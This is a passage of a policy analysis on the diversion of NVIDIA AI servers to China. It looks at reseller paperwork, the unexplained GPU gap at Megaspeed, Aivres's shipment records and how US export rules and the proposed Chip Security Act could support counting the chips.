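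Adding up such invoices could count servers twice. The two that Bloomberg saw cover a sale from Sharetronic to its subsidiary, so there may be an earlier invoice for Sharetronic's purchase of the same servers. Only serial numbers could show that the invoices covered the same 308 servers.

Serial numbers could also help establish where the servers came from. Sharetronic says it obtained its equipment through legal channels and has no business relationship with Supermicro. Dell says it has no record of the alleged sales. These statements could all be accurate if the servers went through resellers, because neither manufacturer would have dealt with Sharetronic directly. The invoice dates overlap with the weeks in spring 2025 when, according to the US Department of Justice, Company-1's servers were going to China. Nothing published connects the two cases. But if investigators had the serial numbers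 of the 276 Supermicro machines, Supermicro could look up the customer for each one in its shipping records.

### Who could have noticed

The resellers in these cases produced a good deal of paperwork, but different people saw different parts of it.

| Case | What the reseller put on record | Who could see it | What exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keelung | A site and end user in Taiwan | NVIDIA and Supermicro | A customs stop and possibly a drugs case |
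| EarthMade | End users and destinations abroad | The American government | Not public, but a Malaysian official learned of a Chinese buyer |
| Singapore | End users, in statements to suppliers | Dell and Supermicro | An anonymous tip |
| Sharetronic | Models, quantities and prices | The tax authority and, in part, a credit agency | Loan papers that reached journalists |

Resellers can probably report reliable quantities, at least when they want to, and the number of servers was seldom the problem in these cases. Prosecutors know that Flying Tiger ordered 130 servers and that one of EarthMade's orders was for 27. The Sharetronic invoices list 276 machines of one make separately from 32 of another.

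No one found any of these servers by comparing firms' unit counts. This is weak evidence against reconciliation because no regulator was collecting the counts. Customs stops, tips and leaked loan papers depend on luck, and schemes that had none of them may still be undiscovered.

Sellers sometimes notice false buyers before shipping anything. In October 2023, prosecutors say, a man claiming to act for a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with controlled chips. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he signed a certificate stating that the servers weren't destined for China and later paid more than $20 million towards them. By February 2024 the purchase had apparently fallen through. If the charges are right, the certificate was as false as the papers in Keelung, but this time NVIDIA and Supermicro had tipped off the authorities, according to The Daily Signal.

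### Which resellers should report

A regulator could require every reseller to report each server it receives and sells. This would leave no gap for small firms to exploit, but the regulator would first have to find all the resellers. It could start with NVIDIA's whitelist, though that would leave out anyone who trades in servers without approval. The reports would also miss brokers who never hold servers. For example, the head of Long Wins allegedly passed on a Chinese buyer's details but apparently never held any of the servers.

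Even if several resellers reported honestly, the same servers could be counted twice, as could also happen with reports from tray and rack makers. To prevent this, each report would have to name the buyer and seller and list the servers' serial numbers.

A dishonest reseller could still submit figures that balance perfectly. Flying Tiger could have reported 130 servers received, none sold and 130 in stock at Chief Telecom. The regulator would gain a specific claim, but would still have to check it against customs records and the site's power supply.

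A threshold would cut the number of reports. NVIDIA and Supermicro already use eight servers as the trigger for a site visit, and in the four cases, every order whose size is public was well above that. But the trigger applies to each order separately, so a buyer could avoid it by splitting 130 servers into only 19 orders of seven or fewer. A reporting threshold should therefore apply to a year's total purchases by a company and its affiliates.

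Even an annual threshold would leave some GPUs unreported. If firms handling fewer than eight servers a year were exempt, each could trade up to 56 GPUs a year without a report, and 100 such firms could trade 5,600. A smuggler who wanted to move 308 servers this way in a year would need 44 companies that looked unrelated, each with its own bank account, plausible site and approval to buy. That is possible, but it is much more work than forging one company's papers. The limit could also be lower, since filling in a form is a small burden for a firm that can buy a $300,000 server.

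The regulator could instead require the assemblers to report each first buyer and any later sale they learned of. Far fewer firms would have to report, and they already have the serial numbers and the first buyer's name. Later sales would be much harder for them to track. NVIDIA and Supermicro forbid buyers of B300 servers to resell them, so a buyer who breaks that rule is unlikely to tell either company. In the EarthMade case, the manufacturer might have reported a sale to a Californian company and heard nothing about later sales.

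Employees of the assembler may also have reasons to hide a bad sale. Three of the eight people charged over the Keelung exports worked for NVIDIA or Supermicro. The shipping system should therefore send the quantities and serial numbers directly to the regulator, so that salespeople cannot change them. An inspector who earns nothing from the sale should report the result of a site visit.

The best arrangement is probably for assemblers to report every serial number and first buyer, and for resellers above a low annual threshold to report each sale. Each server would stay registered to its seller, who would be responsible for it, until the next holder confirmed receipt. Shavit's proposal likewise holds each owner responsible for missing chips. Resellers below the threshold would not have to file routine reports, but they would still be responsible for servers registered to them.

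Under such a rule, Flying Tiger would have remained responsible for all 130 servers unless another company had registered as their holder. It could have invented a company to confirm receipt, so the regulator would still have to check new holders. The rule would be harder to enforce for EarthMade's 27 servers, because a recipient in Kuala Lumpur doesn't have to obey an American reporting law. The manufacturer could make registration a condition of sale, warranty and repairs, and require EarthMade to impose the same condition on its customers. If the recipient never registered, the servers would stay in EarthMade's name, and an American regulator could ask Lui where they were.

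## The 50,000-chip gap at Megaspeed

Nobody compared unit counts in the reseller cases, but journalists have tried to do so for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, since its founding in 2023. NVIDIA's staff had visited its data centres and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, more than a third of the imports. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, quotes both counts.

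Nobody has shown publicly where those GPUs are, or even that all 50,000 exist. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no charges against it were public as of 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, and became the largest buyer of NVIDIA hardware in Southeast Asia within three years. It rents GPUs to customers including the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which American rules allowed at the time as long as the GPUs stayed outside China. Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a summary of Bloomberg's findings, reports that Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. It later imported equipment worth about 800 times that amount without explaining who paid for it.

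### From customs records to GPUs

The import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the firm Big Trade Data, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). These records describe shipments of servers, so someone had to work out how many GPUs each one contained.

*A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (The New York Times, 2025) includes a record from another trade-data platform that shows why it is hard to count chips from trade records. In June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, imported $25.4 million of servers with H800 GPUs, a lower-specification relative of the H100. The published fields include the model, value, ports and tariff code, but not the number of servers. The description, "H800 80G MODULES*1", probably means one eight-GPU baseboard per server. If so,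 reading it as one GPU per server would give an eighth of the true GPU count.

An analyst who doesn't know the quantity would have to estimate it from the shipment's value. At $250,000 to $300,000 per server, the shipment would have held 85 to 102 servers, or roughly 680 to 810 GPUs.

Prices also allow a rough check on the total. Bloomberg's figures work out at about $34,000 per GPU. That seems a little low, because more than half of the imports were Blackwells, which cost more than older models. PC Gamer, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a sale of 32 GB200 racks for about $100 million, or $43,000 per GPU. The 27 servers that EarthMade bought cost about $35,000 per GPU. If half the GPUs were bought at each of those two prices, $4.6 billion would cover about 117,000 GPUs, and the gap would shrink to 31,000. The average price would have to be about $53,000 to close the gap completely.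 Errors in converting dollars to GPUs could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Volume discounts or low customs valuations would mean that the true number of imports was higher.

### What the visits counted

NVIDIA catalogued "servers and racks", and somebody converted those into GPUs too. The published accounts don't make clear whether NVIDIA's staff read serial numbers or switched any machines on. The figure of 86,000 covers equipment that Megaspeed owned at the sites NVIDIA visited, so it would leave out servers that Megaspeed had sold to somebody else in the region or kept at a site NVIDIA didn't know about. Cryptopolitan reports that NVIDIA's description of Megaspeed's data centres differed from the company's own public account.

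The model names tell an auditor more than the totals do. NVIDIA's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells at the data centres. If "a few thousand" means 5,000, and both site figures come from the same visits, the comparison looks like this:

| | Imported | Seen at data centres | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blackwell | At least 68,000 | 5,000 | At least 63,000 missing |
| Older models | At most 68,000 | 81,000 | At least 13,000 too many |
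| Total | 136,000 | 86,000 | 50,000 missing |

Megaspeed can't have more older GPUs than it acquired, so something is wrong with these figures. The customs data may be incomplete, which would fit Bloomberg's "at least." Or Blackwells may have made up more than half of the value, rather than half of the units as Thairath reports. At $43,000 each, half of $4.6 billion would buy about 53,000 Blackwells, leaving 83,000 older GPUs. That is close to the 81,000 in the table and would mean that nearly all the missing GPUs are Blackwells.

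On either reading, subtracting one total from the other doesn't show which GPUs are missing. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them are Blackwells and counts the 50,000 as about 111,000 H100-equivalents in its wider estimate of smuggling.

### Possible explanations

The simplest innocent explanation is that the missing GPUs were in storage. Blackwells were the newest equipment, so they were the most likely to be waiting for space and power. But most had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's report, a long time to store such expensive machines.

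Megaspeed had also stored equipment before. In September 2024 an American export-control official visited its data centre in Malaysia and found NVIDIA products still packed, the Times reports. This worried officials because some companies show equipment to inspectors and then ship it elsewhere. They suspected that some of the chips had gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence.

Equipment in transit can explain much less. Bloomberg's import count runs to November 2025, when another batch of Blackwells arrived, and NVIDIA may have made its catalogue before then, so it could have missed that batch. But the earlier Blackwells can't have been in transit for half a year.

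The customs data cover two countries, so they may count some servers twice. A server that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia would appear in both countries' import records. According to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), NVIDIA had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, so the November batch could be such a transfer. It could also be an old order or a purchase from another seller. Double counting would explain the whole gap only if Megaspeed had moved about 6,250 eight-GPU servers between the two countries, which seems unlikely.

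The suspicious explanation is that somebody sent the GPUs to China. The missing models fit that explanation, because Blackwells were the most valuable GPUs and the ones the United States was least willing to let China buy. But they were also the most likely to be uninstalled for ordinary reasons, so the pattern doesn't strongly favour diversion. A slide deck that Megaspeed circulated to investors in 2024 is harder to explain innocently. It described a large cluster in "a specific area" without naming the place, and investigators later found a Chinese company with the same branding advertising jobs working on restricted NVIDIA GPUs near a site in Shanghai.

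Several of these explanations could be true at once. In the terms of a material balance, the sum for Malaysia and Indonesia together is

unaccounted difference = imports − exports − GPUs in data centres − GPUs in warehouses

with transfers between the two countries left out of both imports and exports. Bloomberg's report supplied estimates of imports and of GPUs in data centres. Without the other two figures, 50,000 is the most that could be missing on these numbers, and the true remainder could be zero.

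### NVIDIA's answer

NVIDIA told Bloomberg that it had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. It declined to say whether the stock in the warehouses matched the missing quantity. A count of that stock would have done much to resolve the question, and NVIDIA would have needed one to confirm that nothing had left.

NVIDIA's statements also became more cautious. In mid-November 2025 it said the GPUs its partners had shipped to Megaspeed "are where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. If that meant 95%, about 6,800 GPUs were still unidentified. In October NVIDIA had described Megaspeed to the Times as a "small commercial cloud", which is an odd description of a company with even 86,000 GPUs. It had also confirmed that Megaspeed hadn't placed an order for months.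 It gave no reason, even though NVIDIA had stopped selling to the company in June.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, testified under oath to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that the staff who visited Megaspeed's data centres had found no evidence for the claims of diversion. When pressed, he said the staff got the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026). The boxes held equipment that Megaspeed hadn't installed. When NVIDIA's general counsel heard about them, he put Megaspeed on the no-ship list.

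The reluctance to open the boxes weakens the warehouse explanation considerably, because a company with 50,000 GPUs in storage could prove it by opening them. It doesn't prove the boxes were empty, and NVIDIA may have looked inside on a later visit. But the statement that visits found no evidence of diversion means much less if the staff couldn't examine the goods most likely to be missing.

NVIDIA is also poorly placed to judge whether its own sales are lawful, because it wants them to be. This is one more reason to want a count from someone else. According to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, Huang accepted at the same hearing that people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

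### The shipment list at Aivres

Aivres, a server maker in San Jose, California, does have a count of the chips. The Times found that it supplied most of the nearly $2 billion in shipments to Speedmatrix. Aivres has ties to Inspur, a large Chinese technology company that the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. The corporate-records firm WireScreen describes Aivres as Inspur's American subsidiary, while PC Gamer reports that Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Legal experts told the Times that Aivres could buy NVIDIA chips freely because it is based in California and records its sales as an American company.

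Like any assembler, Aivres should have a list of the servers it shipped, with each server's serial number and GPU boards. An auditor could have used the list to test each explanation.

| Explanation | What the list could establish | What the auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion error | The number of GPUs in each server | Nothing more for these servers |
| Double counting | How many different servers Aivres shipped | Customs papers for later transfers |
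| Equipment in transit | When each server left | Delivery papers |
| Stock in a warehouse | Which serial numbers should be there | A visit to the warehouse |
| Diversion | Which serial numbers to look for | A visit, or a server found in China |

The list would therefore settle how large the gap is, but not where the missing GPUs went. Even the delivery address might not help much. The Times followed Speedmatrix's registered address on the shipping records to a run-down storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign.

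If a missing server turned up in China, the list could connect it to Megaspeed. Gigabyte, another server maker, did something similar when one of its servers with banned NVIDIA chips turned up in Shanghai. The company said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

Aivres's list would cover only part of the imports. The shipments the Times traced add up to less than half of Bloomberg's $4.6 billion, and Epoch AI infers from the press reports that NVIDIA also supplied Megaspeed directly. An auditor would need a list from every supplier to replace the figure of 136,000.

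Aivres's links to Inspur are a reason to check its list. No one has publicly accused Aivres of falsifying records, and it didn't respond to the Times. But if a supplier had helped divert servers, it could leave them off the list or assign them to another customer, which would make the gap at Megaspeed look smaller.

NVIDIA's sales to Aivres are the obvious check on the shipments Aivres reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NVIDIA sold Aivres 100,000 GPUs, and that Aivres reports 60,000 shipped to Megaspeed, 30,000 shipped to others and 10,000 in stock. The totals match, but Aivres could still have sent Megaspeed 70,000. If the extra 10,000 came from the reported stock, a stocktake in San Jose would find them missing. If Aivres had reported them as shipped to another customer, the auditor would have to ask that customer how many it received. Malaysian import records are a further check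 because Aivres doesn't keep them, although importers and exporters supply much of the information in them.

Singapore's police have sought records of this kind for their inquiry into possible false declarations about servers that several companies, including Megaspeed, sent through Singapore to Malaysia. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) names Supermicro as a supplier with relevant information and says it gave only "limited cooperation". The ministry doesn't make clear whether Supermicro sold anything to Megaspeed itself. Singapore asked the American authorities for help with the company in July 2025 and several times afterwards, and says it received little.

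### The case in 2026

In February 2026 Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia, Bridge Data Centers, told its lenders that another company would take over the 65 to 68 megawatts reserved for Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports the change, citing Bloomberg. At 14 kilowatts per server, that much power could run about 37,000 Blackwells, not counting cooling, so many of the missing GPUs could plausibly have been awaiting installation at this site. Any servers already there had to be moved or transferred to another company. The 2025 catalogue is therefore out of date, and an auditor would have to count again.

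Megaspeed's ownership may matter more than the chip count. If the company were Chinese in practice, its purchases could have broken American rules even if all 136,000 GPUs were still in Southeast Asia. NVIDIA says that its own review found no Chinese shareholders. In September, C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, described a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. C4ADS also gives the $4.6 billion import figure but attributes it to press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm Bloomberg's count.

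Singapore's inquiry, which began in February 2025, has produced no charges against Megaspeed. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Alice Huang over the possible false declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

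Malaysia may be able to supply the missing export figure, though it would cover only declared servers. The country's trade ministry said in November that it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) reports that Malaysian police have been investigating alleged diversion since April 2025, but that the home minister declined to say whether they had found evidence.

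The United States opened its investigation in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked NVIDIA for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. If NVIDIA's answer included serial numbers, the government may already have much of what it needs for a proper reconciliation. American agents also inspected Megaspeed on site in Singapore that June. They can't have counted many servers there, because the servers had gone on to Malaysia.

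House Democrats asked Commerce for documents on 19 November 2026, with a deadline of 1 December. AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that the Democrats want to know whether NVIDIA influenced Commerce's Megaspeed inquiry. NVIDIA had contacted the investigators in August 2025 and asked to meet one of them. The company says it consults officials to answer questions and get guidance, and Commerce's export-control bureau says it works "strictly by the book". EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) adds that the Democrats asked whether Commerce had halted the inquiry or handed it over. Neither article mentions a request for the number of GPUs.

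Megaspeed has promised its own count. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. Because Megaspeed is paying for the census, a total alone would persuade few people. A list of serial numbers would be far more useful, since investigators could compare it with the suppliers' lists and choose which machines to switch on.

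## United States export rules and Nvidia's checks on server makers

No American export rule appears to require a buyer, or the server assemblers that supplied it, to list serial numbers, so Megaspeed can decide whether its census will include them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, mostly wants to know who is behind an order. It makes its most detailed demands of chip plants and packaging firms.

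### Chip plants and packaging firms

A plant that makes chips designed by other companies may not know what a chip is for or who will end up with it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that China's Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule, addresses this problem.

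Under the rule, when a plant or packaging firm wants to export an advanced logic chip, roughly one made with a 16-nanometre process or finer, BIS presumes that the chip is a powerful data-centre accelerator. The exporter must then follow the licence rules for accelerators unless it can overcome the presumption. In a final rule in April, BIS (2026) restated three ways to do so.

| Way out | Who qualifies | What the plant or packaging firm does |
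|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | A company that BIS has vetted and listed by name | Checks the list |
| Authorised designer | A company that meets set criteria, such as a headquarters in a trusted country | Vets the customer and reports to BIS |
| Approved packaging firm | A packager that BIS has vetted and listed by name | Confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors |

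An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a front company couldn't get a copy of one through the third route if the packaging firm checked the chip properly. Phone chips could usually pass. Companies apply to a government committee to join either list.

BIS has changed the terms twice in 2026. Its April rule postponed stricter criteria for authorised designers, which were due to take effect on 13 April. In November it closed some of the routes to designers in countries that need a licence for accelerators.

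Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists new reporting and know-your-customer duties among the rule's effects. But the reports cover authorised designers, not approved ones, and BIS's first list of approved designers included NVIDIA and AMD. A total based on these reports would therefore probably omit most of the world's accelerators. The packaging firm's check applies to a chip's design, not to the number of chips packaged, so a firm that packaged 200,000 chips and recorded 100,000 would still have confirmed the transistor count correctly.

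So the law doesn't require a count of accelerators at the chip plants either. But it gives BIS a list of vetted firms and a process for receiving their reports, and adding a quantity to those reports would be a modest change. BIS has no similar list of approved server assemblers.

### What server assemblers must do

A Taiwanese company that builds a server in Taiwan must follow American export rules if the server contains Nvidia GPUs. BIS claims authority over foreign-made products that depend on American technology, and its November rule keeps that authority worldwide for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

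Before shipping a server, the assembler has to work out whether it needs a licence, which depends on the destination and the buyer. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains guidance that BIS issued on 31 May 2026. An assembler needs a licence to supply a subsidiary of a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the subsidiary is in a country to which shipments normally need no licence. The assembler must therefore find out who owns the buyer as well as check the delivery address.

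A seller must also take warning signs seriously. Under the export regulations, a company "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, so a seller can't protect itself by choosing not to find out. It must keep its export records for five years and produce them if BIS asks.

BIS may soon apply its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they own at least half of. It made this change in September 2025 but then suspended it, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The change might not affect Aivres, the Californian server maker that supplied Megaspeed, if Inspur really owns only a third of Aivres's parent company.

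None of this requires server makers to report how many units they receive and ship. Licence applications and American export declarations give quantities, but each covers a particular transaction. Nobody has to submit opening stock, receipts or closing stock, and a regulator can't draw up a material balance without them. A plant in Texas that sells a rack to a data centre in Texas may not have to file anything with BIS.

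An assembler could therefore comply with every rule without ever adding up its GPUs. It probably does add them up, for its customs accounts or stock control. BIS could ask for the records and add up the GPUs itself, but it would have to go company by company, usually after something had made it suspicious.

### Licences for five more countries

The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. It also covers transfers within each country, which is useful for counting chips because a server that goes from a Malaysian factory to a Malaysian data centre crosses no border and leaves no export declaration.

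If the rule had existed in 2023, Megaspeed's suppliers would have needed licences for Malaysia and Indonesia, and BIS would have had the quantities from their applications. Investigators would not have had to estimate imports from customs data, although journalists still would. But a company may ship less than its licence allows, so BIS would need the deliveries made under each licence to count GPUs.

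The licence requirement doesn't apply to buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, as long as certain reports are filed. According to Morrison Foerster, the reports must come from the exporter, the re-exporter (who sends the goods from one foreign country to another) or the company making a transfer within a country. In many cases that should be a server assembler. If Quanta sold a rack to an American cloud company and shipped it from Taiwan to Malaysia, Quanta would probably be the re-exporter. If the cloud company owned the GPUs and had paid Quanta only for assembly, the cloud company might have to file instead.

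BIS's summary of the rule refers to "certain reporting requirements" without describing them, so it doesn't show whether the reports include the number of GPUs or anything else that would help count them.

| If the report contains | A regulator could |
|---|---|
| Only the buyer and its headquarters | Check who qualifies for the exclusion |
| The model and quantity as well | Estimate GPUs sent to each country |
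| Serial numbers as well | Remove duplicates and match servers to NVIDIA's records |
| The data centre's address as well | Send someone to look |

Duplicate reports could be common. For example, an American company might receive servers at a warehouse in Singapore and later move them to its data centre in Malaysia, where both movements require a report. If the reports lack serial numbers, a clerk with enough time might still be able to match them by date and purchase order.

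Even ideal reports would leave out American data centres, most of Europe and whatever the assembler still had in stock. But they could be combined with licence records to give a fairly good figure for GPUs supplied to Malaysia's data centres, which is one of the hardest numbers to establish in the Megaspeed case.

Malaysia could use that figure. On 1 December its minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Malaysia has asked the United States for the customers' names. If American officials have the reports but can't share them, Malaysian inspectors may not know which buildings to visit.

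The exclusion also relies heavily on where a company has its headquarters. EarthMade and Aivres are both Californian. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes another prosecution, in Tampa, in which the alleged buyer of GPUs bound for China was Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a property deal. A front company is no harder to set up in the United States than in Kuala Lumpur, though an American one should be easier to prosecute.

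BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so commenters could still persuade it to add serial numbers to a report that companies already have to file.

### Counting computing power

The same rule creates a separate duty for data centres that rent out computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that since 2009 BIS had not treated cloud computing as an export. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent GPUs that it couldn't buy. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries.

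"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers. It takes fewer of the newer GPUs to reach it. Operators must add up the TPP of data centres linked to work as one, so a company can't stay below the threshold just by spreading servers over several buildings.

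A data centre that already provided this much computing power before the rule was published has 90 days to get a licence. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the 90 days as time for companies with pending or continuing chip sales, but in the Federal Register text it applies to the data centres. A separate 30-day allowance, with conditions, covers shipments already on their way.

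This part of the rule does little directly to help count accelerators. An operator that rents out 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company needs this kind of licence, while one with 50,000 GPUs and no Chinese customers doesn't. But operators have to know how much equipment serves each customer, and BIS has a new reason to inspect their records. An inspector visiting to check the customers could also scan some serial numbers.

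### GPUs on their way to a factory

Server plants in the five countries would struggle if every box of GPU boards needed a licence. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), included an exception for factories called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. It lets eligible private companies receive controlled chips to develop, make or store products. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, but it kept this exception, according to Morrison Foerster.

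The exception makes sense for manufacturing, because the plant isn't the end user, but it also lets GPUs enter a factory without the licence that would have recorded their number. The servers that leave may need a licence or a report, depending on the buyer. Suppose a Malaysian plant starts a quarter with no stock and uses the exception to import 20,000 GPUs from Taiwan.

| Movement | GPUs | Record that BIS would have |
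|---|---:|---|
| Boards received from Taiwan | 20,000 | No licence |
| Servers to an American company in Malaysia | 12,000 | A report |
| Servers to a Thai company | 5,000 | A licence |
| Servers to the United States | 2,500 | No licence |
| Stock at the end of the quarter | 400 | None |

The plant should have 500 GPUs left but has 400. BIS can see exports of up to 17,000 GPUs, if the report includes a quantity and the Thai buyer took everything on its licence. It cannot tell that 100 are missing from the plant. American customs has an import record for the 2,500 GPUs, and NVIDIA knows how many it sold, so the government could find the other numbers if it had a reason to look.

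A simple fix would be to make the exception conditional on reporting a quarterly stock balance. Freedom from individual licences is valuable to the plant, which already needs stock records to run its production line. American foreign-trade zones work on much the same terms. An assembler that didn't want to report could apply for licences instead.

### The limit on sales to China

One American rule does depend on a total. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, allows case-by-case licences for exporting some chips to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, one condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.

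If sellers ship 400,000 GPUs of one model for use in the United States, up to 200,000 can go to China and Macau. Establishing the US figure requires knowing where the servers containing those GPUs ended up. NVIDIA sells many of its GPUs to server assemblers and, in its published accounts, only estimates where the assemblers' customers are.

Smuggling can raise the legal limit on sales to China if the smuggled GPUs are counted as American sales. Suppose that American resellers bought 40,000 of the 400,000 GPUs and sent them abroad. The true American total would be 360,000, and the cap should be 180,000 instead of 200,000. A regulator with assemblers' lists of first buyers could at least identify the sales to resellers and ask what happened to those GPUs.

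The rule also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and lets the laboratory choose a representative sample from each batch. But the laboratory tests what the chips can do and doesn't check how many are in the shipment.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon add a duty to check on chips after delivery through the Chip Security Act, which was not yet law on 5 December 2026. The act is most likely to pass as part of the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the bill's final text to come out in December.

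In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to that bill, apparently including this one (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time, which Political Wire, citing Politico, calls a significant endorsement (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The act's chances have evidently improved, but its terms could still change.

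An earlier version of the bill, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have required chips, within 180 days, to have a way of verifying their location. It would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. CSIS objected to the 180-day deadline because changes to a chip's design and manufacture usually take two or three years.

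The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year. Exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that could, as far as is practicable, reliably reveal illegal diversion. The mechanism needn't be inside the chip. The Commerce Department could choose options such as "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination or location checks over a network.

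An inventory with serial numbers would give an auditor the receiving end's count to compare with the assembler's shipping list. Location checks could cover far more machines, but CSIS notes that big cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond may just be switched off. That would make it hard to tell the 50,000 GPUs in the Megaspeed gap from ordinary uninstalled stock.

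Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that audits should be random or at very short notice because "periodic" visits give a buyer time to move things. According to EconoTimes, Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in Company-1's warehouse, which allegedly contained replicas. This supports Rehman's argument, though better timing alone wouldn't have exposed the replicas.

An assembler would be involved mostly through the duty to report diversion, if Congress keeps it. In the 2025 version, that duty falls on exporters, which often include assemblers that ship abroad. Exporters would report only what they find out, so a seller that never visits its customers would have little to report, while one with an active compliance team might have to report several customers a year and lose their business. Congress could correct this incentive not to look by requiring a minimum number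 of visits, or by making the first report a routine one that every exporter files.

The March version covers chips exported to foreign countries or moved within them. It would not cover a sale from a Texas plant to a California reseller until someone shipped the servers abroad. If that person lied on the export papers, the approved destination would also be false, but an inspector could visit it and discover that the servers were not there.

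### NVIDIA's conditions

NVIDIA already imposes stricter conditions on some sales than the law does. The Keelung case made some of these conditions public, including the whitelist, the ban on resale and the site visits for large orders of B300 servers. Chen (2026), in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, reported on 1 July that NVIDIA was tightening its checks again after the investigations of Supermicro and Albatron. NVIDIA isn't known to have published the new terms or to require assemblers to report how many GPUs they have in stock.

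On 30 November NVIDIA said it would appoint a compliance officer who would report to Jensen Huang and to the board, according to EconoTimes. The reporting line to the board is the more important one, because the officer should be able to go straight to the directors, whereas Supermicro's compliance chief reports through the general counsel. Whether the officer can also stop a shipment is at least as important, but that is unclear from EconoTimes's account.

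Three days later Huang gave the Senate his account of the visits to Megaspeed and the boxes the company didn't want examined. He also accepted that people smuggle computers with NVIDIA chips into China, so NVIDIA evidently knows that its checks miss some of these computers.

### How much NVIDIA can demand

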